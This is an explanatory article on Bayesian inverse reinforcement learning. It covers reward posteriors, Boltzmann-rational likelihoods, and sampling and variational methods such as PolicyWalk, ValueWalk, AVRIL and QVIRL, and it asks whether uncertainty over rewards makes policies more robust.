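# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: does keeping uncertainty over rewards make policies more robust?

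## What is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and what would "more robust" mean?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. These methods take a record of behaviour, such as a driver's manoeuvres on a slip road, and produce a probability distribution over the goals that could explain it, whereas most related methods give one best guess. A robot or computer program can then choose its own actions using the whole distribution. Supporters expect this to make its behaviour more robust, but whether it does depends a good deal on what "robust" means.

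### Rewards, policies and returns

The field models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities.) A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, usually discounted over time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts for 0.81.

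The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. If that policy is optimal, this is the optimal Q-value, or Q*. It summarises the long-run consequences of an action in one number. Braking early on a slip road may bring no immediate reward and still have the highest Q*, because it leads to a safe merge a few seconds later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, but writing the reward function is often the hard part. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the speeds of two cars closer together and −1 for one that drives them apart. This captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind,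 and every such addition needs more tuning.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. The usual argument for learning the reward instead of copying the policy directly is that the reward function is, in Ng and Russell's words, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). For example, if a road becomes slippery, a driver's earlier movements may be useless to a learner, but the driver's goal of arriving quickly and safely is still as good a guide as before.

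### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

However, behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Andrew Ng and Russell made this problem, which they called degeneracy, a central issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed for this reason.

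Ambiguity causes more trouble when the candidate rewards are all plausible. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which gave the method its name, describes a world with four states, s0 to s3, and an expert who takes action a1 in all of them. From s1, that action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3. All other moves are certain. The expert may value s1 and keep returning to it, or may value s2 or s3 and go to s1 because it offers a 0.3 chance of reaching each. All three explanations are reasonable, and the choice among them doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to reproduce the policy in that world. But suppose a new action led straight to s2. A learner that had settled on the s2 reward would take it, while one that had settled on the s1 reward would not.

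Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by having their algorithms pick, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals, with a further preference for small rewards. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, this amounts to reporting the single most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to lie near zero. The older method therefore also had a prior, but it discarded the rest of the posterior distribution.

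Learning a single reward function discards two kinds of uncertainty. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ambiguity that would remain after any number of demonstrations from the uncertainty due to having seen only a few. They also point out that the applications that have reached real-world scale, including route-finding in Google Maps and automated driving in heavy traffic, have generally learned a single reward function. The Bayesian approach is much less tested at that scale.

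### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the demonstrations, a list of states together with the action the demonstrator took in each. Bayes' rule then reads:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any evidence. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would have behaved as observed. P(D) is the likelihood averaged over all candidate rewards, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R after taking the evidence into account.

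The likelihood is where the psychology enters, because nobody can compute it without a model of the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward under R, and is not, for instance, trying things at random to see what happens. They assume that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or in response to earlier events. Given the reward, each choice is then independent of the others, and the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. For a single choice they make better actions exponentially more likely, an assumption known as Boltzmann rationality. In the form that Bajgar and colleagues use, the probability of action a in state s is

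P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the demonstrator in that state, and the Q-values are those that belong to R. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the demonstrator takes the better one half the time if β is 0, 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 5. The formula contains no transition probabilities. The chance that the world responded as it did is the same under every candidate reward, so it cancels when one divides by P(D).

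In a simple example, two candidate rewards, A and B, are equally probable beforehand, and the demonstrator chooses between two actions with a β of 1. The observed action is better than the alternative by 1 under A and worse by 1 under B. A demonstrator with reward A would choose it with probability 0.73, and one with reward B with probability 0.27. Each demonstration of this action therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72. The probability of A rises to 0.73 after one demonstration, 0.95 after three and 0.99995 after ten.

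An occasional mistake by the demonstrator does little damage. If seven demonstrations out of ten favour A and three favour B, the odds are e⁴ to 1 and A still has probability 0.98. A method that assumed a perfect expert would have to reject both rewards. The speed of learning depends directly on β. With β at 5, one demonstration multiplies the odds by about 148.

### How much the likelihood takes for granted

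The sum in the denominator depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir treated it as a constant. Suppose that under A the observed action is worth 1 and the alternative 0, while under B they are worth 10 and 11. Without the sum, the likelihood is higher for B by a factor of e⁹, about 8,100, even though a demonstrator with reward B would have leaned towards the other action. With the sum, it is higher for A by a factor of e, as before. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the original likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. Later work has mostly adopted the version with the sum.

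*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a respectable argument for the exponential shape itself. It starts from the requirement that the relative probability of two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, regardless of which other actions are available. For any three actions, the probability ratio between the first and the third must equal the ratio between the first and the second times the ratio between the second and the third. So adding differences in value has to multiply ratios of probability, and if better actions must also be more probable, only an exponential function meets these requirements.

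The requirement is easy to violate, though. If a demonstrator has two equally good routes, the formula assigns each a probability of one half. If we paint a line down the middle of one route and count it as two, the other route's probability drops to one third, though the demonstrator's preferences haven't changed. Pitis accepts that the requirement fails for similar or redundant actions, and offers the axioms as a guide to how an agent should choose. A likelihood for human demonstrations needs evidence about how people actually choose, which the axioms don't provide.

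β has difficulties of its own. It appears in the formula only multiplied by Q*, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and choices alone cannot separate a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns rewards inferred from people's comparisons of a language model's outputs, describes the standard practice as treating β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead give β a prior and infer it along with the reward.

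*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise a reward, not learning or exploration. A low β therefore does not represent a demonstrator who is still learning what works. A beginner's errors shrink with practice, which conflicts with the assumption of a stationary policy, so the paper adds a separate assumption that the learner's estimates of value approach the true ones over time.

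### Why alignment researchers took the idea up

Much of the interest from AI safety comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of machine intelligence, in which designers give a machine a definite objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine pursues the wrong thing more effectively. Rohin Shah, in a summary of the book for the Alignment Newsletter, quotes the three principles Russell proposes instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

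Bajgar and colleagues observe that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning fits this scheme closely. The prior expresses the initial uncertainty, the demonstrations supply the behaviour, and the agent looks for a policy that does well under a reward it does not know. Russell also hoped that an uncertain machine would ask questions and accept being switched off. Shah agreed with much of the book but thought that a model connecting behaviour to preferences would be extremely hard to get completely right. He was not convinced that people could rely on correcting its mistakes as they came up.

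### Four meanings of "robust"

"Robust" can mean at least four properties here, and a policy can have one of them without the others. Rewards A and B are enough to distinguish these properties. A policy's regret under a reward function is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that function. An agent that copies the demonstrated action has a regret of 0 if A is true and 1 if B is true.

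*Low expected loss over the posterior* is the most modest of the four. Ramachandran and Amir average the regret over the possible rewards, weighted by their posterior probability, and look for the policy with the smallest average. After one demonstration, B has a probability of 0.27, so the expected regret of copying is 0.27.

An average can hide very bad outcomes, so someone who has to live with the result may care more about *a bearable worst case over the posterior*. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen worst share of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues name it as an alternative to expected return. After one demonstration, B makes up all of the worst 10%, and the average regret within that share is 1. After three demonstrations, B makes up a little under half of it.

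| Demonstrations | Probability of A | Expected regret of copying | Average regret, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

The posterior is enough to calculate both columns of regret, but not to assess *good behaviour in situations the evidence did not cover*. If a reward C agrees with A about the demonstrated choice but disagrees with it somewhere the demonstrator never went, each demonstration multiplies the odds between A and C by exactly 1. The odds therefore stay where the prior put them, however many demonstrations there are. An agent that keeps C in its posterior has some reason to be careful when it reaches the new place, unlike an agent that has settled on A, but whether it takes the right amount of care depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir left a version of this question open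 at the end of their paper, asking how well a learned reward or policy would hold up if the learner's actions had different effects from the demonstrator's.

The most demanding property is *good behaviour when the model itself is wrong*. A model is misspecified when its prior, set of candidate rewards or likelihood does not contain or match the truth. If the demonstrator chose once and then repeated the action nine times out of habit, the ten records hold the evidence of a single choice, and the correct probability for A is 0.73. The formula treats the choices as independent and gives 0.99995. B's probability falls from about one in four to one in 22,000, although the repeats add no evidence. Looking at the worst 10% doesn't help, because it comes from the same mistaken posterior. Shah worried about this failure in connection with off switches. In his view, the really bad outcomes come when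 misspecification makes an agent confident in a wrong reward.

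## How is the distribution over rewards computed, and how accurate is it?

Applying Bayes' rule to two candidate rewards takes a few lines of arithmetic, but realistic problems have far more candidates. If a robot moves on a grid of 64 squares and each square could have any of ten reward values, there are 10⁶⁴ possible reward functions, and most applications allow a continuous range of values. Researchers can't check them all, so they approximate the posterior. Some approximations make an agent much more confident than the evidence justifies.

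### Why there is no simple formula

Two parts of Bayes' rule resist calculation. For 64 squares, computing P(D) means integrating over 64 dimensions. The likelihood depends on the optimal Q-values, and these depend on the reward in a complicated way, through the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions available in each of them. The Q-values in one state therefore depend on the best Q-values in the states that follow, and so on. A small change in the reward can also change which action is best. No general formula gives Q* directly from R, so an algorithm has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward.

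Estimating the Q-values for a single reward is quick on a small grid. But *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training a deep neural network to do this easily takes hours, and that a sampling method would have to repeat it thousands of times.

### PolicyWalk: a random walk through the rewards

Ramachandran and Amir get around P(D) with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a distribution by taking a random walk. The walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so a long record of visits approximates the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, writes a reward function as a list of N numbers, one per state, and considers only the points of a regular grid in this N-dimensional space. It works as follows:

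1. Pick a random reward function on the grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring reward functions at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward, and check whether any action in any state now beats the policy's own choice.
4. If so, compute the new optimal policy, starting from the old one.
5. Divide the posterior probability of the new reward by that of the old one. If the result is at least 1, move to the new reward. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the result, and stay put if the move fails.
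6. Go back to step 2.

The check in step 3 avoids most of the planning. With the policy fixed, the Bellman equation no longer contains a maximum, so the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. If the policy is still optimal, these are the optimal Q-values and no planning is needed. If it isn't, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly, and a few rounds of policy improvement are enough to find it.

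Step 5 needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so P(D) cancels. In the earlier example, one demonstration gave reward A a probability of 0.73 and reward B 0.27. A walk between these two always accepts a move from B to A, and accepts a move from A to B with probability 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. In the long run, it spends 73% of its steps at A. The walk must sometimes move to a less probable reward, because otherwise it would get stuck at the nearest local maximum and miss the rest of the distribution.

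The walk can still get stuck. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, warn that with a high β even similar rewards may have extremely different likelihoods, which traps the search near a local peak. With two actions and a β of 50, changing the difference between their Q-values by 0.1 can change the probability of a single choice by a factor of almost e⁵, or about 148. Topper and colleagues wanted only the single most probable reward, so they could artificially flatten these differences during the search. A method for sampling the true posterior can't flatten them as freely.

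Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk comes within a small error ε of the posterior in a number of steps that grows only as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The proof requires a uniform prior and a maximum reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that the limit on rewards is not really a restriction, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

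However, shrinking the rewards changes the likelihood unless β changes as well. With 1,000 states, rewards of at most 0.001 and a γ of 0.9, no Q-value can exceed 0.01, and a demonstrator with a β of 1 would choose almost at random. Raising β to 1,000 would make the demonstrator competent again. But β appears in the exponent of the bound used in the proof, so the guaranteed number of steps would then grow exponentially with the number of states. The theorem is therefore reassuring mainly when the demonstrator's choices carry little information. Chan and van der Schaar add that it doesn't apply to infinite state spaces.

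Ramachandran and Amir also compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's method on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator was a learning agent that they stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, and its policies lost substantially less return. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, which makes the result more impressive. But Ng and Russell designed their method for an optimal expert, so imperfect demonstrators put it at a disadvantage.

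These comparisons test the average of the sampled rewards. To check the distribution itself, Ramachandran and Amir plotted the sampled rewards of two states in a 16-state problem beside the rewards that had produced the same behaviour. The two plots look similar, but comparing two states is a weak test of a 16-dimensional distribution.

### ValueWalk: starting from the Q-values

The Bellman equation is hard to solve for Q* when R is known, but trivial to solve for R when Q* is known:

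R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The inverse Bellman equation computes rewards from Q-values by subtraction, without planning. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 8 and always leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the action's immediate reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used this shortcut to build an MCMC method called ValueWalk. At each step, it proposes a complete set of optimal Q-values and computes the corresponding rewards. It then multiplies the prior probability of those rewards by the likelihood calculated from the Q-values. Converting between Q-values and rewards stretches some regions of the space and squeezes others, so the method also applies a correction factor, although leaving it out made little practical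 difference. They proved that ValueWalk targets the true reward posterior, as PolicyWalk does.

The calculation is also smooth enough to have a gradient, once a soft version replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose points that are far away but still probable. PolicyWalk takes small random steps, and its successive samples are so similar that a thousand of them may hold no more information than a handful of independent ones. A fair comparison has to count the time per effective sample, meaning the time to produce the equivalent of one independent draw. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) measured it in seconds on three grids, and included a version of PolicyWalk that uses gradients too:

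| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Using gradients makes it about 13 times as fast, and starting from the Q-values makes it a further 24 times as fast. On the nine-state grid, the rewards that the two methods sampled did not differ significantly in statistical tests, so the speedup doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

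In the nine-state grid, the demonstrator walks to a goal square with a reward of 10, where the episode ends. An accurate posterior includes both positive and mildly negative rewards for that square, because a demonstrator might head for the exit to escape worse rewards elsewhere. The goal's reward is negative only in samples where other squares also have negative rewards. Listing a separate range for each square would not show this dependence. Several of the individual distributions are also clearly lopsided.

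For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values, and computes rewards only at a chosen set of points. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) applied it to three standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Training took 2 to 19 hours, although their largest network had just two layers of 24 units. The fastest existing Bayesian method needed one to five minutes.

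### AVRIL: one Q-function for many rewards

That method was Chan and van der Schaar's Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). It uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. One chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the mean and variance to match the posterior as closely as possible. This usually means maximising the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

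In AVRIL, a neural network takes a state and outputs a mean and a variance for its reward. This alone doesn't remove the planning problem, because every reward drawn from the distribution would still need its own Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar therefore train a single second network to produce one set of Q-values, and tie it to the reward distribution. Writing q for the reward distribution, they maximise

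log-likelihood under Q − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

added up over the demonstrated steps. The expression inside the last bracket is the reward that the Q-values imply for a step from s to s′. The last term is large if q considers that reward probable, and λ sets how much this agreement counts.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint optimisation "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one reward and cannot represent a distribution of them. They hoped the Q-function could at least represent a policy suited to the expected reward. In their experiments on intensive care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics at least as accurately as the competing methods. In the control tasks it could match the demonstrator, though some other methods needed fewer demonstrations.

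But accurate predictions of a doctor's next decision are little evidence that the uncertainty is right. Chan and van der Schaar's main evidence for the uncertainty is a small grid on which the reward's standard deviation is highest where the expert rarely went. The original AVRIL adjusts rewards only at the states in the demonstrations, though, so the high standard deviation elsewhere may just come from the prior. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) found that AVRIL gave an obstacle about the same reward as most other squares, even though the demonstrator had carefully walked around it. Someone who knew how the grid worked could infer from that path that the demonstrator was avoiding something.

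### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) combined the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's shortcut. Their method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), fits a normal distribution to the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it with the inverse Bellman equation. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a short list of numbers that determines how strongly any two Q-values are correlated.

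The correlations between Q-values matter because, under the Boltzmann formula, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values. The demonstrations may therefore determine these differences precisely while leaving the overall level of the Q-values very uncertain. A method that treated each Q-value as independent could not represent this combination.

QVIRL makes several approximations:

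- *The shape of the distribution.* It assumes that the Q-values follow a joint normal distribution, which rules out the lopsided shapes that sampling found.
- *The best next action.* The inverse Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several normal variables is not itself normal. QVIRL compares the actions one at a time and replaces each intermediate maximum with a normal distribution of approximately the right mean and variance, a technique that Charles Clark published in 1961.
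- *The likelihood.* No exact formula gives the average of the Boltzmann probabilities over uncertain Q-values, so QVIRL uses an approximate one. With a β of 2 and an action known to be better by exactly 1, the demonstrator chooses it with probability 0.88. If that advantage has a standard deviation of 1, the approximate probability drops to 0.79.
- *The next state.* In continuous environments, QVIRL usually replaces the average over possible next states with the one that actually occurred.

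QVIRL also departs slightly from the standard variational objective. It averages the probability of each demonstrated action and then takes the logarithm, whereas the standard objective averages the logarithms. This penalises a wide distribution less, so QVIRL should err towards more uncertainty.

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids Q-values in the likelihood. The method also requires demonstrations from other tasks whose rewards are known, and uses what experts with similar rewards did to estimate how probable an action is under a new reward. Mandyam and colleagues proved that, as both sets of demonstrations grow, the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The method works poorly when the reward has many separate parameters, and some estimates were already wrong on a grid with 25. For larger problems, they describe the reward with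 a few features instead.

### How accurate are the approximations?

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested AVRIL and QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, and made some squares end the episode, including the most rewarding tenth. A random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. On each grid, a simulated expert with a β of 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so it could visit at most 25 of the 64 squares.

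| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

A 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. ValueWalk's and QVIRL's intervals do, but AVRIL's contain the true reward only 52% of the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten separate grids.

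Good coverage in the top row shows that a method isn't overconfident, but not that it has learned much. The prior in this test was the same normal distribution that had generated the rewards, so someone who ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior's 90% interval for every square would also have been right 90% of the time. The third row is more informative because it measures how far, on average, one would have to shift QVIRL's reward distribution to turn it into the reference. QVIRL is much closer than AVRIL on this measure, but not identical to ValueWalk. In the bottom row its advantage is small, because its predicted actions differ from ValueWalk's nearly as much as AVRIL's do.

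AVRIL is overconfident because it has only one Q-function. Many different Q-functions could explain a few demonstrations, each with its own reward function, and the true posterior spreads over all of them. AVRIL settles on one and ties its reward distribution to the rewards that this one implies. The width of the distribution then depends heavily on λ. Take a standard normal prior and an implied reward close to zero. The parts of AVRIL's objective that depend on the variance v come to

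½(1 − λ) log v − ½v

which is largest when v = 1 − λ. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this result, although it ought to be one of the main things that determine how uncertain the agent is. With λ at 1 or above, the variance collapses to zero.

In practice, the usable range of λ can be even narrower. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested values of λ on a nine-state grid where the true posterior had standard deviations of roughly 40 to 64. With λ at 0.2, the estimated standard deviations were below 0.2 in five states, and with λ at 0.5, they were below 0.001 in eight. With λ at 0.1, the distribution essentially returned to the prior. Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing λ, and a user without a reference posterior couldn't easily tell which of these results to trust.

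The problem extends to predictions of behaviour. When Bajgar and colleagues (2024) trained AVRIL on a single demonstration of the spacecraft landing, its average log-probability for the expert's actions in new demonstrations was about −10, or a probability of about 0.00005, even though there were only four actions to choose from. AVRIL also tended to become less certain about the expert's actions as it saw more demonstrations, which suggests that it had overfitted the first few.

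All the accuracy figures for the 100 grids come from a favourable case, in which the simulated experts followed the Boltzmann formula and the inference used the same formula, the same β and the correct prior. Under these conditions, an exact posterior has well-calibrated intervals by construction, so any shortfall in calibration comes from the computation. If the model of the expert is wrong, even an exact computation can give intervals that are far too narrow.

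### How far the methods scale

Of the methods described here, QVIRL has been applied to the largest problems. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) trained it on raw screen images from two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, using 20 demonstration games for each. They describe it as the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning to learn from pixels. QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function. Both differences are within the margin of error. AVRIL scored −5.2 on Pong and 658 on Space Invaders. Training QVIRL on one graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle at this scale.

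The demonstrations came from a trained neural network that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, so these experiments don't show how well the method works on demonstrations from human players. The experiments also required more judgement than those on small grids. Bajgar and colleagues built the prior from several measures of similarity between screen images, and weighted these measures separately for each game. Outside small grids, QVIRL users must also set by hand the relative weight of the prior and the demonstrations, which Bayes' rule would otherwise determine. Bajgar and colleagues say the method is robust to that choice.

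QVIRL predicted the expert's moves in new games of Pong much better than IQ-Learn, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 against −12.4. If these are averages per move, which seems likely from their size, an even guess among Pong's six actions would score −1.8, slightly better than QVIRL. The gap between the two methods seems to come mostly from IQ-Learn's overconfidence. It is harder to say whether QVIRL's uncertainty about the rewards is accurate in these games, because ValueWalk cannot produce a reference posterior for problems of this size.

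## Does being uncertain about the reward change the policy by itself?

A posterior over rewards can make an agent safer only if it changes what the agent does. The simplest way to use it is to average each policy's return over the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and pick the policy with the highest average. Under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that does this behaves exactly like one that is certain the average reward is the true reward.

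### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route over a kind of ground that never appeared in the demonstrations, or a long route over familiar ground. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a more dramatic version, in which a robot built for grass and dirt paths comes across lava. The delivery robot has two candidate reward functions, which differ only in whether the unfamiliar ground is harmful. The demonstrator never crossed that ground, so the demonstrations don't favour either candidate, and the probabilities of both come from the prior.

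| The unfamiliar ground is | Probability | Return of short route | Return of long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | −20 | 6 |
| Average | | 7 | 6 |

The short route is worth either 10 or −20, with a mean of 7, and the long route has a mean of 6, so a robot that maximizes mean reward takes the short route. A robot certain that the routes are worth 7 and 6 would do the same. The uncertain robot therefore acts as if the short route were worth 7, a value its beliefs rule out.

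The first robot would switch to the long route if the probability of harm rose above 13%, or if the harmful return fell below −30, but only because either change lowers the average return. The robot would be just as willing to take a route with an even chance of returning 24 or −10 as one with a guaranteed return of 7.

### Why only the average reward matters

Ramachandran and Amir proved the general result. Take a fixed policy and let w(s) be the expected number of visits it makes to state s, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to be on a particular square one step and two steps from now, and never again, that square has 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 discounted visits. The return of the policy is then

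return under R = Σ w(s) R(s)

where the sum runs over the states. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world responds to it, but not on the reward, so the return of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. Averaging over the posterior gives

Σ P(R | D) Σ w(s) R(s) = Σ w(s) R̄(s)

where the outer sum on the left runs over the candidate rewards and R̄(s) is the average reward of state s. The right-hand side is the return that the same policy would earn if R̄ were the true reward. Every policy therefore has the same score in both problems, and the same policy comes out best. In a finite Markov decision process, some policy is optimal for R̄ from every starting state at once, so it doesn't matter where the agent begins.

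This policy also has the lowest expected regret. The agent's choice can't change the best possible return under each candidate reward, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected return. A robot that knew the truth would take the short route when it was harmless and the long route otherwise, and would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The short route averages 2.6 less than that and the long route 3.6 less, so the difference between them is still 1.

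*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this to identify when the remaining uncertainty is irrelevant to what the agent should do. Regret is never negative, so if the mean-reward policy has an expected regret of zero, it must be optimal under every reward function that the posterior still allows. If this holds in every environment under consideration, the agent can use the mean reward in all of them and ignore the rest of the posterior.

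### What the average can and can't do

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extended the theorem to a game in which a person first teaches a robot, which then works alone. In its example, they make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is the person's preference and lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot starts with a uniform prior and sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3. It should then act as if θ were 1/6, the posterior mean, and make 90 staples. This is the best choice for every θ below 4/9, so the robot loses no reward by being uncertain.

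If the person makes one of each, the posterior runs from 1/3 to 2/3 and has a mean of 1/2. The robot then makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, because 90 of either kind would be worth only 45 on average. This choice is optimal only if θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, which is a third of the posterior, so it is suboptimal with probability 2/3 even though no other choice has a higher expected return. A robot that was certain of θ = 1/2 would make the same choice, even though it looks like sensible hedging.

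An agent can even get the full benefit of averaging over possible rewards without representing its uncertainty. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. Given new behaviour, the network outputs a single predicted reward for each state, with no measure of how well supported that prediction is. They train it to minimise squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean. They prove that the resulting policies approach the highest expected return under the posterior, given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and new behaviour from the same source as the training examples.

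Their proof also bounds the loss from an inaccurate mean. If the estimated reward is within δ of the posterior mean in every state, the policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, which is 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the width of the posterior, so an approximation like AVRIL, whose intervals are much too narrow, wouldn't harm a mean-reward policy as long as its means were right.

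### When the theorem applies

The result holds only under several conditions, and most of the ways uncertainty can change the policy involve breaking one of them. The agent must expect no further evidence about the reward, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) apply the theorem only to the phase in which the robot works alone. If the robot could still ask someone about the ground, it might do better to delay and ask. The agent must also maximise only expected return. An agent that minimised a measure of bad outcomes such as CVaR could prefer the long route, which is guaranteed to return 6. Schwarzer and colleagues add the technical condition that returns are bounded.

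The transition probabilities also have to be the same under every candidate reward. Suppose the unfamiliar ground is slippery whenever it is harmful, so the robot spends longer on it in those cases. The number of visits then varies with the reward, and multiplying the average number of visits by the average reward underestimates the damage.

Under these conditions the argument is sound, but Ramachandran and Amir claimed slightly more than they proved. A policy has a regret for each possible starting state, and they defined its loss as the p-norm of these regrets, which raises each regret to the power p, adds up the results and takes the pth root. With p = 1 the loss is the sum of the regrets, and as p grows it approaches the largest one. They claimed that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected loss for every p, but they proved only that it minimises the expected regret in each state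 separately. This is enough to establish the claim for p = 1, but not for other values of p.

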